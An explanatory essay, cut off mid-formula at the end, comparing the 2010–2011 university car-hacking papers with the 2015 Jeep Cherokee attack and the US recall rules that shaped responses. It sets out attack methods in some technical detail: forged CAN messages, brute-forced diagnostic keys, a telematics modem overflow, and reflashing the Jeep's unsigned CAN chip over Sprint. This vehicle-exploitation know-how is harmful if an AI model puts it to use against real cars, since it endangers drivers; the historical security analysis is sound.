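# Why the 2010–2011 university car-hacking papers moved carmakers less than the 2015 Jeep demonstration

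## How a car's computers are connected and how safety defects are recalled

Car hacking means controlling a vehicle's functions through its computers. In 2010 and 2011, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Washington showed that an attacker could do this to a mass-market sedan, eventually by telephoning it. They did not publish the car's name, and no mass recall followed. In July 2015, two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, did much the same to a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist drove it on a highway, and they named the model. Within days the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA), recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Both attacks could affect the brakes remotely, so the technical results alone do not obviously explain why the responses differed.

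### Control units and the CAN bus

Small computers called electronic control units, or ECUs, run the engine, transmission, brakes, airbags, lights and locks of a modern car. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, the university teams' 2011 paper (Checkoway, McCoy et al.), cited an estimate of up to 70 ECUs and tens of millions of lines of code in a luxury car. Only the parking brake and the steering still worked mostly without a computer, though some cars could already steer themselves into a parking space.

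Carmakers networked their cars' computers gradually. They first computerised engines to meet emissions limits, which require close control of the mix of air and fuel, as Foster and Koscher recount in *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (2015). (Koscher had been a lead researcher on the university experiments.) Carmakers then added more control units, and engineers found reasons to link them. An airbag controller can signal the engine controller to shut off the fuel pump after a crash, and a transmission controller can request less torque during a gear change to reduce wear on the clutch. A separate wire for every such pair would add cost and weight, so carmakers connected the units to a shared line, usually some version of the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, which the German supplier Bosch began developing in 1983.

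A message on the CAN bus consists mainly of an identifier, up to eight bytes of data and a checksum. The identifier usually marks the type of message, such as vehicle speed, and carries no proof of who sent it. Every unit on the bus receives every message and uses the types its designers programmed it to use. If two units start transmitting at the same moment, the message with the lower identifier goes through, because a zero overrides a one and a unit that sends a one but detects a zero stops transmitting. Urgent messages are given low identifiers so that they get through quickly. The checksum lets receivers reject messages that electrical noise has corrupted.

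The designers, though, were guarding against noise rather than attackers, and they included no check on the sender. Any unit on the bus can send any type of message, and the receiving units cannot tell a forged message from a genuine one. Whoever controls one unit can therefore issue commands to the others.

An attacker has to learn which message does what, and manufacturers mostly keep that secret. But since the bus broadcasts everything, a person with a recording device can log the traffic while pressing a button in the car, then replay the log to see whether the same thing happens. The results are specific to the vehicle, so the message that unlocks the trunk of one car may start the windshield wipers of another. Checkoway and colleagues saw significant evidence that some attacks would carry over between models of one manufacturer, because manufacturers build many models on a few common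 platforms, but they could not evaluate this. Naming a vulnerable model therefore helps attackers as well as owners, and may suggest that other models are vulnerable too.

### Ways in, from the diagnostic port to the telephone

No control unit has a legitimate reason to switch off the brakes entirely, so no ordinary message does it. An attacker who wants to do so turns to the diagnostic commands that mechanics use. Since 1996 US law has required every new car to have a diagnostic port, known as OBD-II, so that inspectors can check the emissions controls, and since 2008 the port has had to work over CAN. In practice, the port connects to at least one of the car's main networks.

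The law requires only basic functions, such as reading engine speed and clearing trouble codes. Many cars also support commands that can override a control unit's inputs and outputs, read its memory or replace its software. The control unit is supposed to refuse the dangerous commands until the sender gives the correct response to a challenge. Foster and Koscher report that some manufacturers used keys short enough to find by trying them all, and that others computed the response by combining the challenge with a known secret in a trivial way. An attacker who gets past this check may be able to take direct control of the brakes at high speed.

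Critics of the university teams' 2010 paper objected that an attacker who has to plug something into the car is already inside it and could cut the brake lines instead. Checkoway and colleagues conceded that this physical-access objection was justifiable. They designed their 2011 work to answer it by looking for a remote compromise, meaning control of the car's computers without touching the car.

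The most important route for such an attack is the telematics unit, the control unit that links a car to the cellular network. General Motors' OnStar is the best-known such service; Ford, Toyota, BMW and Mercedes-Benz had their own by 2011. Telematics units report crashes and engine trouble, fetch directions and let an operator locate or disable a stolen car. The same link is useful to an attacker because it works over any distance with cellular coverage, is largely anonymous, carries data both ways and gives each car its own address. An attack through the diagnostic port no longer always requires someone in the cabin either, since some insurers give drivers a cellular device to plug into it. Foster, Koscher and two colleagues showed in 2015 that they could take over one popular type of these devices by text message.

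Carmakers link a car's computers for convenience, which creates a path from the telephone or the CD player to the brakes. In one car that the university teams examined, the brake controller broadcast the vehicle's speed, and the radio used it to raise the volume as the car went faster. The radio also made the clicking sound of the turn signals, which had once come from the relays. The telematics unit played its audio through the radio and could turn down the fans when a call came in. Some entertainment systems are connected to the CAN bus only so that a dealer can update the software of every unit in the same way.

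Many cars have several CAN buses, and gateway units pass selected messages between them. This separation helps only to the extent that no exposed unit is connected to the buses on both sides or can misuse the gateway. The Jeep's radio module contained the cellular connection and was attached to two CAN buses, according to the FBI's March 2016 public notice *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*.

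### Private, coordinated and named disclosure

A researcher who finds such a flaw has to decide whom to tell and when. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the oldest body that coordinates reports of software flaws, lists the usual practices in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* People in computer security disagree, sometimes strongly, about which of them is proper.

In private disclosure, the researcher reports a flaw to the manufacturer or a regulator, and the public does not learn which product has it. The manufacturer must then confirm the report, decide how urgent it is, and write and test a repair, but customers do not know to ask about it. Researchers can disclose a flaw privately and still publish a paper if the paper describes the attack without naming the product, as the university papers did. This differs from what CERT/CC calls limited disclosure, in which researchers withhold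 technical details to slow attackers while the manufacturer prepares a fix. Leaving out the product's name may also slow attackers, but it keeps owners from learning that their product is affected.

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher and manufacturer negotiate a publication date, sometimes through a third party. They publish together on that date, typically withholding some technical details, and the manufacturer must have a repair or at least some advice ready by then. If they cannot agree, the researcher may publish everything. In a stricter variant, which its supporters call "responsible" disclosure, the researcher sets the date and the manufacturer has to adapt to it.

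Named disclosure means publishing a flaw together with the maker and model. It can come at the end of a coordinated process or, at the other extreme, with less than a day's warning. Either way, the manufacturer has to deal with owners, reporters and regulators as well as the flaw. CERT/CC's guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, makes a point relevant to the Jeep case. It says that a flaw with a brand name and a marketing effort behind it is technically no more dangerous than one without, but the attention can force a manufacturer to reorder its priorities and move staff onto the problem. This point is based on CERT/CC's experience as a coordinator, not on measurement. CERT/CC also warns that if the public hears of a problem before anyone can offer a remedy, attackers have the advantage until the remedy arrives.

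### Who decides on a recall

In the United States, a recall can begin in two ways. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify the Secretary of Transportation, the owners and the dealers. The Secretary, acting through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can also decide independently that a defect is related to safety. The government then publishes an initial decision, hears the manufacturer and any other interested person, and may order the company to notify owners and repair the cars. This process takes time, but it lets NHTSA back an informal request with the possibility of an order.

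Neither route depends on publicity. NHTSA may base an initial decision on tests, investigations, research or other evidence, so in principle a private report could start the process just as a magazine article could.

A defect requires a recall only if it is related to "motor vehicle safety". Congress defined "defect" in the U.S. Code to include any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. It defined "motor vehicle safety" more narrowly, as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. The definition sets no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk.

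Courts have partly defined what makes a risk unreasonable, and NHTSA (2016) summarised their decisions in an enforcement bulletin that September. In general, a risk is unreasonable if the defect will probably lead to more than a negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths, even if nobody has been hurt yet. When the hazard is grave, far fewer are enough. In a 1977 case about carburetors that could set engines on fire, a federal appeals court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many. A defect that causes loss of control may count as safety-related however few accidents it is likely to cause. NHTSA also treats software as vehicle equipment, and considers a software hazard a defect if engineers know its cause, even if nothing has failed on the road. The bulletin is guidance without the force of law, and it came out fourteen months after the Jeep recall,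 but the court decisions behind it date from the 1970s and were available to NHTSA in 2010.

The recall rules fit hacking imperfectly. Some bad carburetors will catch fire without anyone intending it, but a security flaw hurts people only if somebody exploits it. When NHTSA opened an inquiry into the Jeep recall, its *ODI Resume* (2015) listed no complaints, crashes or injuries from the agency's own records, and one item under "other", the researchers' demonstration.

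In an April draft of the bulletin, NHTSA (2016) proposed estimating the likelihood of an attack from the time since the flaw's discovery, the expertise and equipment an attacker would need, the window of opportunity, and how much was publicly known about the underlying system. The agency left these factors out of the final version and deferred cybersecurity to later guidance, but insisted that the subject remained within its authority. In a notice published with the FBI, it gave its reasons in the Jeep case: the flaw gave access to critical controls, a huge number of vehicles were at risk, and exploitation was likely because the researchers were about to publish most of their work. The last reason makes publication part of the risk that NHTSA must assess by law, so a flaw whose details stay private looks less urgent even if the car is just as vulnerable.

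A recall can also be based on a violation of a federal safety standard. This has been of little use in hacking cases, because even NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) is voluntary guidance.

### What a manufacturer must file, and how a recall differs from an update

A manufacturer has five working days to report to NHTSA once it or the agency has determined that a defect is safety-related. *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the company to describe the defect and the risk, estimate how many vehicles have the defect, give a chronology of the events that led to the decision, and provide a plan and schedule for the repair. The company must also identify passenger cars by make, line, model year and dates of manufacture. It therefore cannot recall a car without naming it, and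 a recall for the flaws in the university papers would almost certainly have revealed which car the researchers had tested.

The letter to owners must also describe the defect and evaluate the risk. Under the U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance*, the company has to repair or replace the vehicle free of charge, or refund the price less an allowance. It then reports its progress each quarter. For the Jeep recall, FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles as remedied by early 2017.

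A manufacturer can also issue new software as a product improvement, without a recall. FCA at first planned to do this. According to the chronology that FCA US (2015) gave NHTSA, a company committee approved free updates for all affected owners on 14 July 2015, under an extended warranty and with a letter explaining why the update mattered. Two days later the company released the software as a download and through a technical service bulletin (a notice to dealers). NHTSA asked for a safety recall instead on 21 July, and FCA agreed on 23 July. The recall distributed the same update, and FCA now also mailed it to each owner on a USB drive.

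So a voluntary update and a recall can deliver the same software in the same way. Either can use an over-the-air update, a repair that the manufacturer sends by radio with no visit to a dealer. The recall also required a public statement of the risk and a count of repairs, and it entitled a regulator to ask whether the repair worked. NHTSA has some view of voluntary campaigns, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers to send it copies of their notices about them, but these campaigns do not carry the admission that a recall normally implies.

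FCA tried to avoid admitting a defect. In FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015), the company put the share of vehicles with a defect at zero, wrote that it had not determined that a defect existed, and called the recall voluntary. "Voluntary" meant that FCA had acted before NHTSA ordered it to. But NHTSA's acknowledgement, *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015), described a recall conducted "pursuant to Federal law", and FCA's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, began by saying that FCA had decided that a safety-related defect did exist. Once FCA had filed the report, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification pursuant to a manufacturer's decision* required it to notify owners whether or not it accepted that the cars were defective.

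## The university experiments of 2010 and 2011

Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at UC San Diego, and Tadayoshi Kohno, then finishing a doctorate there, began discussing attacks on cars after seeing an advertisement for OnStar, a telematics service, according to UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award* (2020). After Kohno moved to the University of Washington, the two assembled a team of students and staff from both universities. Stephen Checkoway, the lead student in San Diego, later explained in UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Honored for Pioneering Car Cybersecurity Work* that the first paper covered what an attacker could do after taking over one of a car's components, and the second covered how an attacker could get in remotely.

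The team presented the first paper, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, at a computer security conference in Oakland, California, in May 2010, and the second at another security conference in August 2011. Both papers concern the same model of car, and each university bought one. The team withheld the model's name because it believed that other manufacturers' cars had similar weaknesses, but White identifies the cars as 2009 Chevrolet Impalas in *Allen School and UCSD teams earn Test of Time award*, a 2025 university news item.

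### Bench, jack stands and runway

*Securing Embedded Systems*, Koscher's 2014 doctoral dissertation, describes both studies in detail. The team chose its car model because it had many electronically controlled parts and a sophisticated telematics unit. With two cars, they could check that a result was not a quirk of one vehicle.

The researchers first tested single control units on a laboratory bench, some taken from the cars and others bought as spares. They ran most of the in-car experiments with the car stationary, or on jack stands if the wheels had to turn. A laptop plugged into the diagnostic port ran CarShark, a program the team had written to display traffic on the car's internal networks and send its own messages. The final tests were on a disused airport runway in Blaine, Washington, which was long and straight enough to leave some time to react if anything went wrong.

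The researchers learned a lot by fuzzing, which means sending random messages and watching what happens, though they had expected to need extensive reverse engineering and to have to hunt for each subtle flaw. A large fraction of the random messages changed something in the car. Koscher thought a program that only sent random messages would probably be enough to disrupt any car. Franziska Roesner, then a first-year graduate student, told White that the team's fuzzing once turned the horn permanently on outside the computer science building.

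The brake results also came from fuzzing. Random messages put the brake controller into a test mode that let the team either release the brake system's pressure, so that the brakes did not work, or hold it at full pressure, so that they slammed on. When the researchers described this privately to General Motors, its staff were puzzled and replied that there was no way to make the brake controller turn off the brakes. According to UC San Diego's account, Savage explained that the manufacturer knew how the system was supposed to work, whereas the researchers "only knew what the car actually did".

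### What the laptop could control

With the car on jack stands and its wheels turning at 40 mph, the team could shut down all the engine's cylinders at once. They could also stop the engine from restarting, or keep it running after the driver turned off the ignition and removed the key. They could disable the engine by forging a message that an airbag had gone off. They also ran the heater and the air conditioning, and in some cases the driver could not override them.

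The researchers could lock the brakes individually or in groups, release them, and keep them from engaging. One random message locked the front left brake, which stayed locked even after they cut the power and removed the battery. They had to keep sending random messages until one released it.

The manufacturer's own standard should have prevented some of this. It required control units to reject a command to stop communicating whenever complying would be unsafe, such as in a moving car. All eleven main units that Koscher lists stopped communicating anyway, both with the car on jack stands and on a closed road course. When the engine controller stopped communicating, the speedometer reading immediately fell to zero. The body controller runs the lights and locks and passes information to the dashboard. When it stopped communicating, the instruments froze, so a car that had been going 40 mph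 would keep displaying 40.

The standard's challenge-and-response keys were only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 possibilities. A unit had to permit one attempt every ten seconds, so trying every key would take just over seven and a half days. On the bench, the team found the brake controller's key in about a day and a half. Often they did not need a key, because some critical units carried out diagnostic commands without one, and the telematics unit accepted new software from anybody on the network.

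That last weakness let the researchers bypass the separation between the car's two buses. The brakes and engine were on a high-speed bus, and the radio and other comfort features were on a slower one. The body controller was supposed to regulate traffic between them, but the telematics unit was also connected to both. Using a device on the slow bus, the researchers loaded fewer than 300 instructions into the telematics unit, which then relayed their messages to the fast bus. In principle, any device on the slow bus, such as an aftermarket radio, could have reached the brakes in the same way.

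Some demonstrations combined several of these abilities. One made the speedometer read 10 mph below the true speed, which the team confirmed with a radar gun. Another switched off all the car's lights, including the brake lights and dashboard, at 40 mph or more if the lights were on their automatic setting. A third displayed a 60-second countdown on the dashboard while the car clicked faster and faster, then shut off the engine and disabled the electronic door-unlock button at zero.

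The team also tested an attack that left no trace. Their code waited in the telematics unit until the car reached 20 mph, then turned on the wipers and windshield washer. Once the car had stopped, the code erased itself by rebooting the unit. They ran this harmless version on the runway, but after a harmful one, investigators might be unable to tell whether an attack had caused a crash. Because some attacks would have been hard to recognise afterwards, the absence of known attacks did not show that none had happened. The researchers themselves cited that absence as a reason for owners not to worry.

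### The drive on the runway

For the road tests, one researcher drove the car wearing a helmet, and three others followed in a chase car on a parallel service road. One of the three drove, one filmed, and one sent commands over a wireless link to a laptop plugged into the test car's diagnostic port. After each transmission of one or more messages, the test car's driver described the effect over a walkie-talkie, and the researcher sending commands transmitted a second set of messages to cancel it. The driver could also disconnect the laptop by pulling a cord tied to its cable, but never had to. Earlier safety tests had confirmed that the car would return to normal within a few seconds of the laptop being disconnected.

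The team had little time at the airport, so they repeated only some of the attacks. At up to 40 mph, these worked almost exactly as they had on jack stands. The one difference was that the brake controller had accepted diagnostic commands without its key when the car was standing still, but required the key, which the team already had, above 5 mph.

They then released the brakes, and the driver could not stop the car. Koscher wrote that "no amount of pressure on the brake pedal" had any effect. The experience was frightening even though the driver expected it, they quickly restored the brakes from the chase car, and the cord was within reach. A different message locked the brakes instantly and unevenly, which could have been dangerous at higher speeds. When the researchers sent the same message to the car at a standstill, it would not move even in first gear with the accelerator to the floor.

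The team could fully describe the brake attacks only after driving the car on a road, because on jack stands its back wheels did not turn, which made the brake controller behave illogically. The drive also answered the objection that a moving car might protect itself. The standard was intended to ensure this, but few of the dangerous functions were disabled at speed.

### The reply that the attacker was already in the car

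In the UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering's May 2010 press release, *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, the researchers told owners that they "should not be overly concerned at this time". They explained that such attacks took considerable sophistication to develop and that they knew of nobody targeting cars. They hoped the work would be a wake-up call about future cars, which would have more computers and wireless links.

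All the published experiments depended on a device plugged into the car. The team argued that a mechanic, valet, renter or angry relative could leave malicious code behind after only a moment alone with the diagnostic port. Counterfeit parts were another possible route. But the most common response was to object that the attacks required physical access. Koscher quotes what he calls perhaps the pithiest version of this objection, from the security expert Ken Tindell in *The Register*, a technology news site. Tindell responded with mock surprise ("Well knock me down with a feather") to the news that someone who opens up a computer and rewrites its program can control whatever the computer is connected to.

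Tindell also dismissed as highly theoretical the idea that an attacker could reach the rest of the car through the telematics unit. The 2010 paper had already stated that this was more than theory. The team had counted at least five kinds of digital radio link into the car, had found flaws in its wireless interfaces and could compromise it remotely. But the paper gave no details, leaving those for later work. Readers could examine the evidence for the plug-in attack but had only the researchers' word for the remote one, so critics understandably addressed the plug-in attack and discounted the remote one.

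### Mechanics' tools, compact discs, Bluetooth and cellular

Checkoway and colleagues published the missing evidence fifteen months later. They considered only attackers who never touched the car, and sorted the attacks by how close the attacker had to come. An attacker might work through an object that someone else connected to the car, use a radio signal from within about 300 metres, or attack from any distance. They assumed that the attacker could buy or borrow the same model of car and take it apart, as they had done, but had no inside information from the manufacturer. Apart from the car, the equipment was ordinary: laptops, an audio card, an interface cable and sometimes an inexpensive software-controlled radio.

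The researchers chose the compact disc and the mechanic's diagnostic tool as examples of attacks through other people's objects. The CD player had two flaws. If a disc contained a file with a particular name, the player displayed a cryptic message and then replaced its own software from the disc unless the user pressed the right button. It also mishandled one type of music file, which allowed the researchers to alter a song so that it played perfectly on a personal computer but, in the car, sent messages of their choosing to the other control units. Such a song could spread through file-sharing networks.

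The mechanic's tool was a box about the size of a paperback that connected a dealer's computer to the car's diagnostic port, usually over the workshop's Wi-Fi. It did not check who was sending it commands, so anyone on the same network could reprogram a car attached to it or take over the box itself. The team wrote a program that took over the box, infected each car it was plugged into, and copied itself to any other boxes of the same kind within range.

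In the software that handled Bluetooth, the team found more than 20 uses of a copying function that does not check whether the data will fit. None was clearly safe, and the team was able to exploit the first one they investigated. An attacker needed a phone that the car already recognised. One way was to put a malicious app on the owner's phone, and the team built one for an early Android handset. The other was to guess the car's PIN, since the car accepted attempts even when the driver had not asked to connect a device. Guessing took about ten hours on average, and three trials took roughly 13.5 hours, 12.5 hours and 15 minutes. That is a long time to spend on one particular car, but the team pointed out that an attacker who tried it on a thousand cars leaving a parking garage could expect to get into one of them within a minute.

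Checkoway and colleagues rated each route by how many cars an attacker could reach with it and how much effort it took to develop. The ratings are the team's own judgement and don't include figures for hours or costs.

| Route | What the team did | Noticeable to driver or mechanic? | Scale | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic port (2010) | Plugged hardware into the car | Yes | Small | Low |
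| Compact disc | Replaced the player's software | Yes | Small | Medium |
| Compact disc | Altered a song file | Yes, as a faulty disc | Medium | Medium to high |
| Mechanic's tool | Sent commands through it | No | Small | Low |
| Mechanic's tool | Infected it with a self-copying program | No | Viral | Low |
| Bluetooth | Used a phone the car recognised | No | Large | Low to medium |
| Bluetooth | Guessed the PIN | No | Small | Low to medium |
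| Cellular | Called the car from a laptop | No | Large | Medium to high |
| Cellular | Played a recording into a telephone | No | Large | Medium to high |

Every one of these routes gave full control of the car. This was partly because the team wrote one general package of attack code, tried to deliver it by each route, and did not explore weaker attacks. It was also because the car's buses were linked, and an attacker who reached any of them could exploit those links as the team had in 2010. The researchers had assumed then that manufacturers separated the buses for security, but people in the industry later told them that the reasons were often bandwidth and ease of integration.

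The table also roughly shows the limits of the physical-access objection. The objection was strongest against the attack in the first row, which required the attacker to visit each car. The team rated the self-copying program on the mechanic's tool as taking no more effort, and it could reach far more cars unnoticed.

### How the telephone call worked

The car's telematics unit used the ordinary voice network for its most critical functions, such as reporting a crash, because voice calls worked in places that had no 3G data service yet. Software from a supplier, Airbiquity, converted data to sound and back, as a dial-up modem does. Nearly every popular telematics service in North America used this software. Working out its unpublished protocol was among the hardest parts of the project because it required signal-processing skills that software reverse engineers do not usually have.

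The first flaw was a buffer overflow. Airbiquity's software could handle messages of up to 1,024 bytes, but the code connecting it to the rest of the unit was written for messages of no more than about 100 bytes, because genuine commands were never longer. An oversized message spilled into neighbouring memory, and a caller who composed it carefully could make the unit run their own instructions. This happened before the unit had checked whether the caller was authorised to give commands.

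Even so, the attack failed at first because the line was too slow. The researchers needed to send more than 300 bytes, which took about 14 seconds at about 21 bytes a second, but the unit hung up on any caller who did not correctly answer an authentication challenge within 12 seconds.

The researchers tried several times to work out the secret key behind the correct answers and failed. They then examined the code that checked the answers and found that, for about one challenge in 256, it would accept certain wrong ones. With the car on, each call brought a new challenge, so repeated calls would eventually bring a defective one. The team estimated that this took 128 calls on average. The attack was harder with the car off, because the unit could shut down between calls and restart the same series of challenges.

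Once past the challenge, the team's laptop extended the time limit to a minute, called back and sent the oversized message. The message contained only enough code to make the telematics unit download a larger program from the internet over its own 3G connection. The driver would have noticed nothing, because the unit gave no sign of calls that carried only data.

The researchers also found that the attacker did not need to receive the car's replies. They recorded the attack as an audio file, put it on an iPod, dialled the car by hand from an office telephone and played the recording into the mouthpiece. This worked as well as the laptop. According to *They were very unsure what to do with us* (2021), an account by the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School, the team could then control the brakes remotely from a laptop.

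### Two cars and one command

To control a car after taking it over remotely, Checkoway and colleagues added a small program that connected it to an internet chat server and waited for commands. They could send a command to all the connected cars or just one. In a test, they took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and sent a single command, and both responded simultaneously. For safety, the command only made the audio systems chime.

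The chime was a less serious effect than the brake failure on the runway, but it showed, as the runway test could not, that neither distance nor the number of cars limited the attack. Someone cutting brake lines has to reach each car in person. Other tests used the same connection to send data out of the car. One program periodically posted a car's location on Twitter, and another recorded conversation in the cabin and sent it to the team's server.

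The paper mentions that someone could infect large numbers of cars and release all their brakes at high speed. The researchers called such scenarios highly speculative because nobody had any experience of them, and turned to theft and surveillance, which had clear motives. A thief could collect the locations and identification numbers of many compromised cars, pick out the expensive ones, and unlock them on arrival or sell the service to other thieves. The team tested a complete theft on their own car. They opened the doors, started the engine and bypassed the immobiliser remotely, and an accomplice with no technical skill got in and drove. He moved the car only a short way forward and back because the team did not want to break the steering lock.

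The 2011 paper did not describe another drive like the one in Blaine, and relied on the 2010 paper for what an intruder could do to the brakes. The evidence was sound, since the 2011 paper demonstrated remote access to the same networks on the same model. But readers had to combine the first paper's account of a driver who could not brake with the second's account of a break-in by telephone call to picture a stranger disabling the brakes of a moving car from several states away.

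### Flaws where suppliers' code meets

Checkoway and colleagues noticed that virtually all the flaws lay at the boundaries between code from different organisations. One was in code that somebody else had written to connect Airbiquity's software to the telematics unit, apparently without fully understanding the software's requirements. The researchers found no fault in Airbiquity's software itself. Similarly, the Bluetooth flaw was unsafe copying in a custom-built interface to a widely used software package. In the mechanic's tool, the weak point was a script that joined a proprietary way of changing settings to standard Linux ones. The CD player's ability to replace its own software was probably a leftover in the supplier's code that the carmaker did not know about.

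Errors of this sort occur in all software, but the researchers argued that the car industry was especially prone to them because it bought software the way it bought mechanical parts. A carmaker wrote a specification, and suppliers delivered finished units that met it. The carmaker often never saw the source code, which suppliers were reluctant to hand over because they regarded it as their main advantage. Each supplier could test its own unit against the specification, but assumptions missing from the specification went untested, and the carmaker could not read the code to find them. The team found units from different model years that did practically the same job with completely different software, because the supplier had changed.

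This diagnosis is based on only a handful of flaws in one model and one workshop tool. The researchers could show that the flaws fell into a pattern, but not how common the pattern was in other companies' cars. Still, the diagnosis rests on purchasing practices that they had also learned about from people in the industry, and it explains why GM's staff could sincerely believe that the brake controller could not switch off the brakes.

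The researchers also offered a second, simpler reason. Until recently, an attacker had to be near a car to tamper with it, and anyone that close could do plenty of damage by hand, so carmakers had never had to deal with remote attackers. Personal computers had gone through the same change in the early 1990s, when the internet exposed flaws that had been there all along. The researchers wrote that they hoped carmakers would not repeat the computer industry's mistake of waiting for high-profile attacks before making security a priority.

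Most of the remedies the team proposed were routine. The car should refuse Bluetooth connections that the driver had not requested, and should treat an incoming call only as a signal to wake up and dial out for instructions. Programmers should avoid functions that copy data without checking its size, and should remove the file-transfer and remote-login programs that had made the team's work easier. The team acknowledged that none of this was new. Koscher later suggested that automated testing tools would have found many of the flaws quickly if they had worked on the specialised computers in cars. He devoted the rest of the dissertation to adapting them.

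The weaknesses inside the car were harder to remove. Locking the diagnostic functions once a car had left the factory would have stopped many of the 2010 attacks, but mechanics needed those functions, and a bill then before Congress would have required manufacturers to give independent repair shops and owners more access to them. Critics had objected that an attacker needed physical access to the car, and Koscher suggested making such access a requirement for dangerous commands. A carmaker could close the telephone route by changing one unit's software, but protecting the car from an intruder already on its internal network meant redesigning control units supplied by many companies.

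## The Jeep attack of 2015

In 2013 Charlie Miller, a security researcher at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, controlled a Ford and a Toyota from laptops plugged into the cars. They met the objection that such attacks required physical access, which the university teams had answered two years earlier. Toyota responded that it, like the whole industry, concentrated on preventing hacking "from a remote wireless device outside of the vehicle", and that it believed its systems were robust and secure. Valasek and Miller (2015) wrote in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* that carmakers had made this "such a point of pride" that the pair set out to attack an unaltered car remotely.

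### Choosing the car

Valasek and Miller (2014) had already compared the designs of a large number of cars in *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces*. They asked how many ways a remote attacker could get in, how easily messages could get from those entry points to the units that control the brakes and steering, and what those units could make the car do. They worked from carmakers' documentation for mechanics and did not physically examine the cars, as Valasek (2014) stressed in *Remote survey paper (car hacking)*. According to Dark Reading's *The World's Most Hackable Cars* (2014), they concluded that the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, the 2014 Infiniti Q50 and the 2015 Cadillac Escalade were the most likely to be hacked.

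The Jeep fitted their budget, and its head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen, was connected to both of the car's CAN buses. The car also had driver aids: adaptive cruise control and the collision-warning system could apply the brakes, the lane-departure system could turn the wheel slightly, and the parking system could steer the car into a space. These features work only if the brake and steering units accept commands from the network. In the university teams' car, the steering had still worked without a computer.

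Valasek and Miller cautioned that choosing the Jeep did not mean other manufacturers' cars were more secure. Like the university teams, they had picked a car that looked promising to an attacker, so neither result shows how vulnerable the average car was.

### From the cellular network to the car's controls

The supplier Harman Kardon made the head unit, and Fiat Chrysler sold it under the name Uconnect. It handled music, navigation, phone calls, an optional Wi-Fi hotspot and a cellular connection through Sprint. The unit ran a service that its programs used to send requests to one another. Valasek and Miller presumed that the designers had expected only trusted programs to use this service, but it also accepted outside connections and required no password. One of its functions ran any command it received, with full control of the unit.

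Valasek and Miller hardly had to break in. Four lines of code were enough, and they called the step trivial. The university teams had needed to decode an unpublished modem protocol, exploit a flaw in how the unit checked callers, and fit their attack into a time limit.

They first reached the service over the Wi-Fi hotspot. The way the head unit generated its Wi-Fi passwords made them easier to guess, but Miller joked that an attacker would still have to drive next to the car for an hour, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015). The hotspot's range was about 32 metres, and the pair assumed that few owners paid $34.99 a month for it.

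They then found that the same service was listening on the cellular connection, which owners did not have to pay extra for. They assumed that Sprint's towers would stop one customer's device from contacting another's, so they bought miniature cell towers on eBay, of the kind Sprint supplied to homes with poor reception. This worked, but only at short range.

When Miller and Valasek tried an ordinary Sprint phone instead, they found that Sprint did not block traffic between its devices, so any Sprint device could contact any other, anywhere in the country. From Pittsburgh, Valasek reached the service on Miller's Jeep in St Louis. The attacker had to be on Sprint's network, but a laptop connected to a Sprint phone was enough. Miller (2019) noted in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* that the driver did not have to do anything and the vehicle only had to be on.

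From the head unit, the pair could read the car's location, run the fan, change the radio station and volume, disable the radio's knobs, and put a picture of their choice on the screen. But the head unit's main processor could not send messages on the CAN buses. A second chip did that, and it sent only messages from a mostly fixed list.

The main processor could, however, replace the second chip's software, as it normally did during updates from a USB stick. The chip did not check that new software came from the manufacturer, so Valasek and Miller could install an altered version that passed on any message they gave it. Installation took about 25 seconds and restarted the head unit, which a driver might notice. A mistake could ruin the unit, and Miller broke his own several times during the research.

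The telematics unit in the university teams' car had the same weakness. Miller later wrote that he doubted he and Valasek would have continued if the Jeep's chip had verified its software. They would have shown that they could take over the head unit but not the car. Miller regarded such verification as an established technique.

The last step was to learn which messages operated which parts of the Jeep. The pair had spent a year on this for the Ford and the Toyota and did not want to do it all again, so they worked out just enough to illustrate the danger. They bought the manufacturer's diagnostic system for mechanics, which cost more than $6,700 plus $1,800 a year for a subscription, and recorded the messages it sent. They also bought a spare parking-assist module and studied its software to find out how the Jeep's control units calculated their checksums.

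During the research they attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units tens of times. Miller recalled that the car never reported a problem to Chrysler or took any significant defensive action. Like the university teams' self-erasing code, the attack left almost no evidence.

### How many vehicles were vulnerable

To estimate how many other vehicles had the flaw, the pair scanned the network address ranges that Sprint apparently reserved for vehicles and recorded which vehicles responded. They found sixteen combinations of model and year, from 2013 Ram pickups to the 2015 Chrysler 200. Each vehicle had the same service open to anyone on the network, but the pair did not break into any of them, so they could not be certain that all were vulnerable.

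In one scanning session, Miller and Valasek found 2,695 vehicles, with 21 duplicates according to the vehicle identification numbers. From these two figures they estimated the total by mark and recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, in which fewer repeats imply a larger population. If someone marks 100 fish from a lake, puts them back, then catches 50 and finds that 5 are marked, a tenth of the second catch is marked. The 100 marked fish are therefore probably about a tenth of the population, which makes the total about 1,000.

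If n is the size of the first catch, K the size of the second and k the number of animals in both, the simple estimate of the population is nK/k. Valasek and Miller used a Bayesian version, which gives a somewhat higher figure when there are few repeats:

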